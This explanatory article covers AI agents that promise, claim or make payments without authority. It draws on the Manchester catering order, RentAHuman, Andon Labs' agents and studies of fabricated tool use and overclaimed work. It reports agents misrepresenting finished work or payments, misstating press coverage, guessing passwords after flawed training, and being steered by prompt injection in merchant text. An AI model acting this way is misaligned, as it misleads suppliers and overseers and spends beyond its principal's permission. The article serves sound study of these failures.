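# AI agents that make or promise payments without authority

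## How AI agents pay, and how a payment can be unauthorised

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it send email, place orders and pay for things. The person or organisation it acts for is called its principal. Shopping is the most familiar use. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature, which completes purchases on other companies' websites for the customer. It also describes warehouse agents that detect a delivery, find the bill and start the payment. Agents also hire people. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (JURIST, 2026) describes RentAHuman, where an agent searches profiles by skill, location and price, posts a task, and pays once the person has done it. The platform reports more than 776,000 sign-ups.

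People often confuse two ways that payments by AI agents go wrong. In one, money leaves the principal's account without the principal's permission. In the other, the agent promises or reports a payment, but no money moves. The two usually harm different people and need different remedies. For example, a cap on spending doesn't stop an agent from promising or reporting a payment that never happens. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of what a payment consists of.

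### From a tool call to money in the payee's account

A language model produces text. To let it act, a developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and some blanks to fill in. The model can then answer a prompt with a tool call, a structured request that names one of the tools and fills in its blanks. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives the example of a tool that issues a refund for a lost order. A call to a payment tool might contain little more than a payee and an amount. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Software outside the model receives the call, carries it out or refuses it, and sends back a result, which becomes part of the text the model works from next.

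To carry out a payment call, the software needs a payment credential, which is the card number, account login, token or cryptographic key that lets its holder start a payment. The model itself does not need access to the credential. Davidovic and Tourpe report that some payment companies now issue tokens that let an agent use a payment method the customer approved beforehand, without handling the card details. Other agents operate a web browser and click through a shop's checkout page as a person would. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), warns that agents controlling a screen bypass the permission checks built into the interfaces that programs normally use.

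When an agent pays by card, the rest of the process is the same as for any shopper. The merchant sends the card details through a network such as Mastercard to the cardholder's bank. Herbst-Murphy (2013), in *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*, describes a series of automated tests: whether the card is valid, then whether the account is open, in good standing and able to cover the amount, with anti-fraud controls along the way. Mastercard put its network's average response time at 130 milliseconds in 2012. The bank approves or declines the payment and has a record of it either way.

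After a card payment is approved, the banks clear it by exchanging the details of the sale. Clearing shifts only the liability, and no money has moved yet, according to FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities*, written for US bank examiners. The payment is settled when the money has reached the payee, typically within a few days of the sale. Central banks have a stricter term, final settlement, which CPMI's *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* defines as an irrevocable and unconditional transfer at a moment fixed by law. If an agent makes a mistake with a card, the cardholder can challenge the charge and sometimes get the money back. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a transfer that has reached legal finality may be difficult or impossible to reverse.

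When an agent sends an email reading "I have paid you", it has made one tool call, to an email program. It has sent no payment credential, no bank has checked an account, and there is nothing to clear or settle. Anthropic's guide makes the same distinction for any action with effects in the world, which a model can describe but only a tool can perform.

Even a real call to a payment tool doesn't prove that a payment was made. The model has access only to the tool's description and the result it returns. OpenAI's guide includes a demonstration email tool that prints the message and returns the status "sent" without sending anything. If a payment tool were left in a similar test mode, an agent could report a payment that never happened, and the report would match everything in its records. Confirming a payment requires checking the payment service or the payee's balance.

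### Four kinds of failure

An agent's authority is what its principal has permitted it to do, which may be narrower than what its credentials make possible. The failures can be sorted into four kinds using this definition and the payment chain.

1. An unfunded commitment: the agent makes a promise or places an order that creates an expectation of payment, and has no means of paying. A catering order that an AI agent placed in Manchester is an example.
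2. A false payment statement: the agent asserts something untrue about a payment or an account. Often it claims a fabricated capability, meaning an account or tool it does not have or an action it did not perform.
3. An own-error transfer: real money moves outside the agent's authority because the agent itself got something wrong, such as the amount, the payee or the rule it was supposed to follow.
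4. An induced transfer: real money moves outside the agent's authority because an outsider got the agent to send it. The outsider may tell a false story, or use prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction.

AI agents can make false statements about declined payments as well as sent ones. AI Incident Database's *How not to use generative AI* (2024) describes a PayPal customer who opened a chat with the company's AI assistant in 2024. Before the customer had typed anything, the assistant said that a recent transaction for $23.64 had been declined. The customer could find no such transaction in the account history and had to phone a human to ask about it. False statements like this do more harm when somebody acts on them.

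### An invented example: the $500 advance

Suppose a small company gives an agent an email account and asks it to find someone to build shelves for its office. The agent agrees a price of $1,800 with a carpenter, who asks for a $500 advance to buy timber. The agent replies that it has sent the $500 through a payment service and that the money should arrive by evening. Neither the agent nor the company has an account with that service.

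At this point only two emails exist. The agent sent its reply by calling its email tool. It made no payment call and used no payment credential, because it has no payment tool. The payment service received no request, so it had nothing to refuse. This leaves the carpenter with less evidence than a declined card would, because a decline leaves a record at a bank. The service's support staff would search and find nothing. If the agent had added a transaction number to its reply, the number would not match any transaction.

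The reply first misleads the carpenter. It may later mislead the company, if someone there asks the agent for a progress report and records $500 as spent. The software sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new request, so the false sentence also stays in the agent's working record, and the agent may treat it as true in later emails.

The company still has its $500. The carpenter loses an evening by waiting for the money to arrive. Trusting the email and starting work could waste $350 of timber cut to odd lengths and two days of labour, and mean turning away another customer, which together may come to well over $500. CPMI's glossary calls the general form of this exposure principal risk, the risk that a seller delivers irrevocably but does not receive payment. A worker who is paid only on completion, as on RentAHuman, bears this risk on the entire fee.

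The email about the advance is a false payment statement. If the company had also given the agent no way to pay the $1,800, the original deal was an unfunded commitment, regardless of the email. "I will send $500 tomorrow" would have been another unfunded commitment.

Now suppose the agent holds a working company card, and the owner has told it to pay on completion and never in advance. The carpenter makes the same request. This time the agent calls its payment tool, the software attaches the card, and the bank approves the payment because the card is valid and has enough funds available. A few days later the carpenter has $500. The agent's email about the payment is true, and the carpenter, who knew nothing of the owner's rule, has the money for the timber unless the company manages to reverse the charge. This time the company has the complaint, because its money was spent against instructions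 and may not come back if the carpenter never turns up. This is an own-error transfer, and a spending limit of $1,000 would not have prevented it.

In another version of this case, the carpenter's written quote contains a line addressed to automated assistants, stating that the owner has cleared all advances, and the agent pays because of that line. The transfer is now induced, although the bank's record shows the same card, amount and payee as before. In RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (December 2026), Arzu Abbasova writes that this attracts criminals because they no longer have to fool the person, only the AI that the person asks for help.

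The two card cases can be hard to tell apart. The honest carpenter asked for the money too, so in both cases the agent paid after receiving a message from an outsider. The cases differ in whether the outsider was trying to get the agent past its principal's rules, which can be difficult to establish afterwards.

### Authentication and authority

In both card cases, the bank's systems worked properly and checked the card and the account. Authentication checks that the credential is the right one. CPMI defines it as verifying where a message came from or who a participant is, and that nobody altered the message on the way. A payment can pass these checks and still lack authority if the principal did not permit it. For example, the company's card could be used to pay an advance even though the owner had forbidden advances.

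The gap is easy to miss because "authorisation" has two meanings in payments. In the card business, it is the exchange in which the bank tells the merchant whether it approves a charge. In CPMI's glossary, it is the consent that a participant in a payment system, or someone acting for it, gives to a transaction. A bank can therefore approve a card charge without the owner's consent. South describes the full question as whether this agent may perform this action, for this person or organisation, at this time. Authentication answers only the "who" part of that question.

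Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. The user may have approved a standing connection weeks earlier, so the agent's application can still present a valid access token at checkout. The retailer fills the order because the token is valid and the instruction not to buy is held only in the AI company's systems. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer can show an order through the user's account, the AI company can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All of these records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task the user set.

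Banks also have a partial view, since they may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The article reports that panellists at a November 2026 conference held by The Clearing House, a US payments company owned by banks, examined how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated to software.

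Principals often give an agent only a goal, which is less clear than an instruction such as "Do not buy it". Davidovic and Tourpe give the example of an order to buy the latest book on some topic when it comes out, on any platform, at the best price. The principal never specifies a particular purchase, yet they note that most payment regimes expect a payment order to trace back to an authorised instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. South adds that a click on a button is a clear, auditable sign of what a user wanted, whereas an agent has to work out the scope of its permission from a voice command or a forwarded email thread. Some payments that look like disobedience will turn out to result from a vague instruction that the agent and its principal understood differently. The law has its own tests for whether such payments are unauthorised.

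Engineers have started to build separate systems to answer the two questions. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, while Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) expresses the user's permission as a mandate, a signed record tied to the contents of the transaction. In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Luitel says the proposed work would start with agents inside organisations and address consumer agents that cross company boundaries later.

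A signed mandate reduces the risk of an unauthorised payment, but an outsider can still influence the agent before the mandate is signed. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) cites measurements showing that a merchant's text can steer the shopping decision behind a valid AP2 transaction. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) cites an analysis by Debi and colleagues, who attacked AP2 to test it and found that prompt injection affected both the agent's reasoning and the drafting of the mandate. Checking the credential and the signature would not reveal the interference, because both are genuine.

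## Agents that promised money they could not pay

An AI agent called Gaskell organised an evening of talks at a Manchester hotel on 1 April 2026 for people interested in OpenClaw, the open-source software it ran on. OpenClaw lets people run AI agents on their own computers. The event's web page (OpenClaw Manchester, 2026) lists Gaskell as the host and credits it with organising the meetup "entirely", but the Guardian's report shows that people had to step in at least once, over a catering bill.

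The Guardian reported that Gaskell wrote to about two dozen possible sponsors and misstated the event's press coverage. After the newspaper's reporter suggested food, Gaskell negotiated catering worth £1,426.20, although it had no credit card. Its human helpers stopped the order.

The reporter influenced the event they were covering by raising the subject of food with Gaskell, which limits what the case can show. The suggestion explains why Gaskell looked for a caterer, but not why it negotiated a £1,400 order it had no means of paying for. The reporter had no say over the meetup's money, and a careful human organiser who heard the same suggestion would have asked whoever held the budget before agreeing anything with a supplier.

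The event may not have had a budget. Entry was free, so ticket sales could not cover the bill. The page lists three sponsors but no amounts: Motel One, which is also the venue; Upstash, a data company thanked in the agenda for the raffle; and Equal Experts, a consultancy that supplied one of the speakers. Sponsors of small events often contribute a room or some prizes, so an agent can sign up several sponsors and still have no money for food. The published agenda includes a drink on arrival but no meal, although the event ran from 5 to 9 p.m.

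The misstatement about the press is a separate problem from the catering. Companies sponsor events largely for the attention, so a false statement about coverage misleads them about what they are buying. A sponsor who paid because of it would lose money even if the agent had no payment card.

### What the caterer could reasonably have believed

A caterer who looked up the meetup on the day would have found a named hotel with a street address, a timetable, and speakers with identifiable employers, though an earlier version of the page may have shown less. The event was real, and the booking would have lacked the usual signs of a hoax. The caterer could easily have assumed from this that the organiser could pay for what it was negotiating, and nothing on the page would have shown that it couldn't.

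The page discloses that Gaskell is an AI agent, which would have given a caterer who read it some reason for caution. But Gaskell's entry among the speakers, "Builder, connector, and advocate for AI in the North", could pass for a person's. Even a caterer who knew that Gaskell was an agent could not have inferred from that alone that it couldn't pay, since some agents hold cards and payment tokens.

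The missing card also matters less than whether somebody with money had agreed to pay. Office assistants without a company card book caterers all the time, and their employers pay the invoice. Gaskell's order became an unfunded commitment because nobody had agreed to pay for it, and its helpers' decision to stop it suggests that nobody was going to. The page names no human organiser, so a caterer who wanted to check had no obvious person to ask or to bill. Even if somebody had been legally liable for the money, that might not have helped the caterer much on the night.

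The terms of payment would have mattered more than anything the caterer could look up. A caterer that asks for a deposit at booking learns almost immediately if the customer has no money, while one that invoices after the event learns this only once the guests have eaten. Anthropic gave the same protection to Claudius, an agent that ran a small shop in the company's Project Vend experiment. Claudius could create payment links to collect a customer's money before ordering the goods, which made it less likely to be left with the cost. A caterer could send an agent such a link. An agent in Gaskell's position would have had nothing to pay with, so either a person would have paid by card or the booking would have ended.

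### Agents that hired people and paid them

Some agents that hire people do pay them. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, has an office agent called Bengt. The company's account, *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, describes how Bengt found a worker online to assemble a gym, phoned him with instructions, watched his progress through a camera and paid him ten times the minimum wage.

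Bengt did not tell the worker, Vadim, that it was an AI or that it was watching him. When Andon Labs phoned him afterwards, Vadim said he had already guessed it was an AI because the caller sounded like a bot. He said the payment was fast and he had no complaints. A single interview by the company whose agent had just hired him is weak evidence of how agents treat workers in general. But the case shows that an agent with access to funds can complete an ordinary hire, and that an agent can be honest about money while leaving out other things a worker would want to know.

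Another Andon Labs agent, Luna, runs a shop in San Francisco. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* describes how Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them after the job. Until they were paid, the painters were no better able than the Manchester caterer to check whether the money existed, but Luna, unlike the agent that dealt with the caterer, did have it.

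Luna also offered to lend money to an employee, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, which draws on reporting by Inc. This differs from the invented example of the carpenter's $500 advance because Luna started with $100,000 in the bank, so it could presumably have funded a modest loan, and it reportedly offered the money without saying that it had already sent it. It is unclear whether Luna had the authority to make the offer. Andon Labs had given it a lease and a budget and told it to make a profit, which doesn't obviously include lending to staff. An employee who hears such an offer may put off a bill or turn down another loan, and would be in trouble if the company then overruled its agent.

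Claudius once told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist. The customers were the ones paying, so this was not a promise to pay anyone.

### Going unpaid on RentAHuman

Stories of people working for agents and earning nothing mostly come from RentAHuman, a site where agents post tasks for people. Software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026. Within days, Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reported in its full title that the writer "didn't make a single cent". Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* recounts what appears to be the same experience, from an article by WIRED's Reece Rogers, so the two should probably count as one case.

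Rogers offered his time at $20 an hour, below the site's default rate of $50. No agent contacted him on the first afternoon. He cut his rate to $5 and still heard nothing. He then applied for a task posted on the site that paid $10 for listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, but he "never heard back".

Wilkins does not report that Rogers did the task, so this may not be a case of unpaid work. The more natural reading is that he offered to do it and got no answer, in which case nobody owed him $10. An agent that posts a task is inviting many workers to apply, and it breaks no promise by ignoring most of them.

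On his next attempt, an agent offered $110 for delivering flowers to Anthropic's office and accepted Rogers almost at once. He dropped the job after finding that the delivery was a marketing stunt for an AI startup. By the next day the agent had sent him ten messages, as often as every half hour, asking whether the flowers had arrived. It later wrote to his work email as well. Because Rogers never made the delivery, it is unknown whether the agent would have paid. A third task, putting up Valentine's Day flyers, also came to nothing.

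Rogers lost his time, which counts against RentAHuman as a source of income but is poor evidence that agents cheat their workers. To show that, a case would need a person who finished an accepted task, told the agent so, and did not get the agreed sum, along with some record of where the money was at that point. If the agent's principal had never put up the money, the agent's offer was an unfunded commitment. If the principal had paid the platform, which failed to pass the money on, the agent's promise was funded and the platform was at fault.

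A platform can also be unable to pay certain people. The JURIST commentary on RentAHuman, by an attorney licensed in Iran, notes that the site pays through ordinary card and bank transfers. These methods exclude many of the workers who would gain most from small jobs paid in foreign currency, including people in countries under sanctions and people whose banks can't receive international transfers. When the attorney tried to register from Iran, the site replied that its tasks were not available there. The attorney had not yet done any work, but someone who learned of the problem after finishing a job would be as badly off as the victim of a false promise, even if the agent had told the truth and its principal was willing to pay.

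The "agent" may also be a person. Memeothy, a supposed AI agent, had drawn attention as an employer on RentAHuman. According to a company blog post by Artificial Studio (2026) about reporting by the German newspaper Die Zeit, the journalist, Wolfangel, spoke to three people who had publicly claimed that Memeothy hired them. All three admitted that they had approached it themselves, through direct messages on X. When Die Zeit wrote to Memeothy through RentAHuman, the replies took more than a week and proposed moving the conversation to X, which suggested human involvement. Anyone investigating an unpaid task on such a site would first have to establish whether a person wrote the messages, because a person's broken promise of pay is ordinary dishonesty and is not evidence of how language models behave.

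### Whether the missing card made the order harmless

Gaskell had no card, so its catering order could not take money from anyone's account. An agent that cannot pay has to involve someone who can, and that person can refuse. Some developers choose this protection deliberately. Anthropic withheld a payment interface from Claudius, even after giving it a web browser for comparing suppliers, so that it would always check with a human before buying anything.

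The protection covers the principal, but a supplier starts to bear costs earlier, when it prices the job, and bears more once it believes it has an order. The total of £1,426.20 is given to the penny, which suggests that somebody had priced the catering in detail.

The caterer could have lost more, depending on when the order stopped. Suppose food and hired staff make up half the price, and the caterer buys the food two days ahead. If the helpers cancel a week before the event, the caterer has lost the time it spent on the quote, plus the profit on any other booking it turned down for that evening. If they cancel on the morning of the event, it may also have spent about £700, and much of the food will not keep. If nobody cancels and nobody pays, it has spent the £700 and worked the evening, and must try to collect payment from a customer that has no bank account.

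In Manchester the helpers did intervene. If they did so before the caterer had bought anything or turned away other work, the order probably caused no more harm than some wasted correspondence, and "harmless" may be roughly right. But the order was stopped because people noticed it. With less attentive helpers, the caterer would have arrived and the agent would have had no money to pay.

Workers are more exposed to loss than caterers in one respect, because they cannot resell work they have already done. A caterer whose order is cancelled may find another use for bottled drinks or frozen food, but a painter who has painted a shop for an agent with no money cannot take the work back.

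Giving Gaskell a card would have moved the risk to the cardholder, as with the carpenter's advance, and the helpers might have learned of the order too late to stop it. The painters and the gym assembler were paid because Andon Labs had accepted that kind of risk and given its agents access to funds.

Protecting suppliers takes an extra step beyond keeping the card away from the agent. A human check at the moment of payment comes too late for a supplier who has already acted on the agent's email. Either a person has to check before the agent commits to anything, or the supplier has to know that the check is still to come. Gaskell could have told the caterer in its first message that no order was final until a named person confirmed it, and given that person's phone number.

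## Why agents claim actions and accounts they do not have

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run computer code, although it had no tool for doing so. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues describe how they collected hundreds of conversations with the model, some with people and others with a second AI model that probed for this behaviour. They then used software to search the transcripts for claimed actions that the model could not have taken.

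When challenged, o3 tended to make up more. In one conversation, it gave a user a very large number and claimed to have checked with a program that the number was prime. When the user pointed out that it wasn't, o3 attributed the mistake to a copying error and still claimed that the program had run. Elsewhere, it claimed to have done its calculations on its own laptop.

The researchers were looking for false claims, so the number they found doesn't show how often models make them in ordinary use. They found such claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer, than in the company's other models.

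An agent with an email account but no payment tool is in much the same position as o3 was. If a carpenter writes back that the $500 hasn't arrived, the agent might blame a delay at the bank, which would leave the carpenter worse informed than before.

### Tests that take the tool away

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens by giving models a fixed set of requests they cannot fulfil. The researchers wrote two requests for each of 296 tools, covering areas such as web search, transport, healthcare and financial transactions. In one test, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the model has no tools. In the other, the user describes a task, and the model has only an unsuitable tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right answer in both is to admit that the tool is missing. A separate model judged the replies,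 and the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand.

When asked for the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, replied that it had used the address tool and found the restaurant at "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". When asked to look up reviews of a different restaurant, the same model replied that it had no access to a tool for that.

The table shows the percentage of replies the judge marked as hallucinated, for ordinary models and for related versions built to reason at length.

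| Model | No tool, ordinary | No tool, reasoning | Unsuitable tool, ordinary | Unsuitable tool, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.5 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 74.3 | 54.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7 | 6.1 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-671B | 10.8 | 17.6 | 33.8 | 42.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 21.3 |

The larger models did much better when they had no tools, but still failed often when they had the wrong one. The second test is closer to the situation of an agent like Gaskell, which could send email but had no card. Its results are also harder to interpret, because the judge counted any use of the unsuitable tool as a hallucination, so some of these failures are clumsy attempts at the task rather than false claims. The instructions also told the model to call functions if needed, which may have encouraged such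 attempts.

Anthropic ran a similar test for its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. It gave models 500 requests to run code, read a file, query a database or do similar tasks, without connecting the tools they needed. Earlier Claude models frequently wrote a fake tool call followed by a fake result. Mythos Preview consistently said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command for the user to run.

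According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on that report, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 84.8% of the requests, compared with 61.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 35.1% for Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 reached 89.5%, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). Anthropic chose the requests partly for Opus 4.6's tendency to hallucinate on them, so the gain over that model is smaller than it looks. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 still invented something on more than a tenth of the requests.

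### False reports of finished work

Agents also make false claims when their tools work and the job is possible. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of 100 to 519 documents, then compared each agent's report with the record of what it had opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a document as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

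In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. Every model gave misleading reports in most of its incomplete reviews, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the documents, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

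These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. An agent sending one payment has much less opportunity to leave part of the job undone.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what agents said at the end of a task with the state of the system. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents that report their own completion claimed success in 75.8% of the tasks they failed. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% across models.

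*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case closer to a payment, in which an agent was booking flights through a web browser. The agent clicked on the page and reported success without taking the snapshot that would have shown it the result. It then created two real Google Calendar events marked "confirmed", with flight numbers and a reservation number, and told the user that the booking was complete, though it had never verified the confirmation. The calendar entries make the error more dangerous because a traveller who checks them sees what looks like a second source for the booking.

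None of these experiments measured how often agents falsely claim to have paid somebody. Yin and colleagues included financial tools but did not report a separate rate for them. AppWorld's simulated apps include a copy of Venmo, but its 75.8% figure covers failures of every kind. Two of Smyth and colleagues' document collections were the code of a billing service and a payments service, but the agents only had to read it. The experiments make an invented payment unsurprising, but they don't show how many emails reading "I have paid you" are false.

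### Imitation of ordinary correspondence

A language model learns to write by predicting text, much of it by people who could do what they said they had done. In business letters, people often answer a request for an agreed advance with "I have sent it". A model could write that sentence because it fits the correspondence, even if the model has no account to send money from. It may invent a payment service for the same reason, since people arranging a payment normally name one.

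Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on business letters, but there is indirect evidence that models describe the results of actions before they happen. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested 13 models in a format where the model writes an action, waits for the result, and then writes its final answer. The study examined 469 failed runs by commercial models in which no tool call took place, and in 462 of them the model had written the action and the final answer together. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before carrying out the action, so the answer contained the result the model expected.

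The software partly caused this because it did not stop the model from writing past the point where a tool result should have come back. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format. Across the models, the rate of fabricated tool use in failed runs ranged from zero to 42.5%. A developer who sees an agent inventing payments should therefore check the software around the model before concluding that the model is dishonest.

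Smyth and colleagues saw something similar when agents reviewed mathematical proofs. Some agents approved a proof with a planted error after restating the faulty step correctly. The researchers suggest that these agents described the proof they expected instead of the one they had, but they did not test what caused this.

### Training that rewards the appearance of success

Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing false claim can score as well as finished work, and may score better than an honest admission of failure. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for o3's false claims about its own actions.

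Smyth and colleagues describe a second way that training could go wrong, though they tested neither this explanation nor the first. If the training tasks were easy enough, a model might always have done the work it reported. The training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would only show up later, on harder tasks.

Yin and colleagues tested the effect of training, though not this exact mechanism. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on synthetic tool tasks, scoring it on the outcome. When it had no tools, its hallucination rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. Training it on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also raised the rate, so a habit of calling tools cannot be the only cause.

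They then repeated the tool training without asking the model to write out its reasoning, and the rate reached only 41.4%. They take this as evidence that the reasoning matters more than reinforcement learning itself. But the model trained without reasoning also learned the task less well, scoring 0.28 compared with 0.45, which could explain some of the difference. To test the reward explanation directly, researchers would instead train two copies of a model on the same tasks and have only one copy's grader check whether the reported work took place.

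One of Advani's results fits the reward explanation poorly. Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents have more incentive to make false claims as the real work gets harder, because claiming success stays easy. But Advani found more false success on easier tasks, where agents claimed to be done after hardly looking around. The two studies used different tasks, so both patterns may be real, but difficulty alone doesn't predict when an agent will overclaim.

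There is better evidence that faulty rewards can teach agents to exceed their authority. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes training tasks that showed a login screen without supplying a password. Some of these tasks rewarded the model for guessing common passwords. Anthropic then tested Claude models on new tasks with the same obstacle, and every model tested tried to guess the login in every run. Anthropic has since removed the affected tasks from future training. If an agent with this habit had no payment account, it might try to get into one, which is a different failure from pretending to have one.

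### Lost records and pressure from the other party

An agent may also have lost the record of what it can do. Transluce's researchers pointed out that OpenAI's reasoning models did not keep their private reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. When a user asked o3 how it had arrived at a number, the model no longer had that reasoning and may have made up a plausible answer. Agents that run for weeks have a broader version of this problem, because their software shortens old records to make room for new ones. This could erase a note that the agent does not have a payment account yet.

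None of these studies deleted such a note to see what the agent would do. But Smyth and colleagues found that agents make false claims even when no records are lost. They made sure that every document collection fit within each model's working memory, and the record that contradicted the agent's report was still available to it.

They also tested the main agent when it had less direct knowledge of the work. In half of 1,200 runs, they required it to give parts of the review to helper agents and combine their findings, and in the other half they forbade this. Using helpers raised the share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3% and halved the share of all runs that explicitly but falsely claimed a full review. But among reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. This is only weak evidence that secondhand knowledge makes reports less honest,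 because reviews left incomplete despite the helpers may have been unusual in other ways. If a company has one agent negotiate and another pay, the negotiator also relies on secondhand knowledge, and it might repeat the other agent's claim to have paid without checking it.

When a supplier keeps asking for money, pressure is the most natural explanation for an agent's false claim, because a reassuring answer ends an awkward exchange, at least for that day. Researchers have tested the effect of pressure with MASK, a set of questions that establishes what a model believes and then pushes it to say something else. According to the notes on Mythos Preview, it avoided contradicting its stated beliefs in 95.4% of cases, compared with 90.3% for Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, did worse than any Claude model since Mythos Preview.

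Mythos 5.1's decline came from instructions in the system prompt, the text in which a developer tells the model how to behave. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, the model recognised in its reasoning that the claim was false but promoted it anyway because it judged the harm to be low. This shows that instructions can lead a model to say things it knows are false. It is weaker evidence of how an agent would respond to a carpenter asking for an overdue advance, which no experiment here tested. Pressure can't be the whole explanation, since nobody pressed Smyth and colleagues' agents to claim that they had read everything.

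### Mistakes and knowing falsehoods

An agent that says "I have paid you" may mistakenly treat the payment as having happened, or it may have some internal representation that no payment took place and make the claim anyway. The email and the carpenter's loss are the same in both cases, but the remedy may differ. Better information about its tools could correct a mistaken agent, but would do little for one that already had the information and ignored it.

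Most studies deliberately avoid the question of why agents make false claims. *MCAIR* (2026), which proposes using a model's internal activity to detect false reports, defines a report as unfaithful if it says the agent completed a task that it did not complete. An honest report of failure counts as faithful. Neither this definition nor Smyth and colleagues' considers intent. Smyth and colleagues do show that the agent had the evidence in front of it, but this does not establish intent, because people also misreport things they could have looked up.

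*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of the field, describes one way an agent can make an honest mistake. The agent wrongly assumes that it can do the task with what it has, and carries on. If no suitable tool exists, it may pick an irrelevant one or make one up. By this explanation, an agent names a payment service because it has never considered whether it has an account there.

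Excuses like o3's copying slip could be a cover-up, as they usually would be in a person, or the model could have treated its own earlier claim as true and produced an innocent explanation for the wrong number. The excuses alone aren't enough to tell which.

The best evidence in these studies that a model knowingly made a false claim about an action comes from inside the model. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In one conversation, the model wrote two strategies for a computer game's opponent and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no way to run code. The translations at that point described the model as never having run the test and inventing a story that it had.

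The same investigation also found an apparently opposite pattern, in which the model took a serious step the user had not asked for, while the translations indicated that it represented the user as having approved. The equivalent for payments would be an agent that sends money in the mistaken belief that it has permission.

These findings show that both patterns occur but not how often, because Anthropic selected transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged. The translations also come from an AI model and can be wrong. Yin and colleagues used a simpler method, training classifiers on the model's internal activity to tell correct replies from hallucinated ones. The best reached about 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a weak difference in activity doesn't show that the model represents its claim as false.

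A test of payment claims could borrow the method of MASK. Researchers would first ask an agent what payment methods it has, with no supplier in the conversation, and then have a supplier ask it for an advance. An agent that correctly answers "none" and then tells the supplier it has paid is unlikely to be confused about its tools. One that names an imaginary account both times is more likely to be mistaken.

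### Instructions and training to decline

Telling the agent not to do it is the easiest remedy, but it barely helped in the one experiment that measured it. Yin and colleagues added a sentence forbidding the model to use any tool it had not been given. The hallucination rate fell from 90.2% to 87.5% when the model had no tools, and from 100% to 98.9% when it had an unsuitable tool. The model was small, and its training had just made it unusually prone to hallucinate, so a stronger model might follow the instruction more often.

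Listing the available tools is not enough either. In the unsuitable-tool test, the instructions contained a complete list, yet every model in the table failed more often than it did in the test with no tools. The two tests used different requests, so the list may not have caused the extra failures. But a developer can't assume that an agent will notice when a list lacks the tool it needs.

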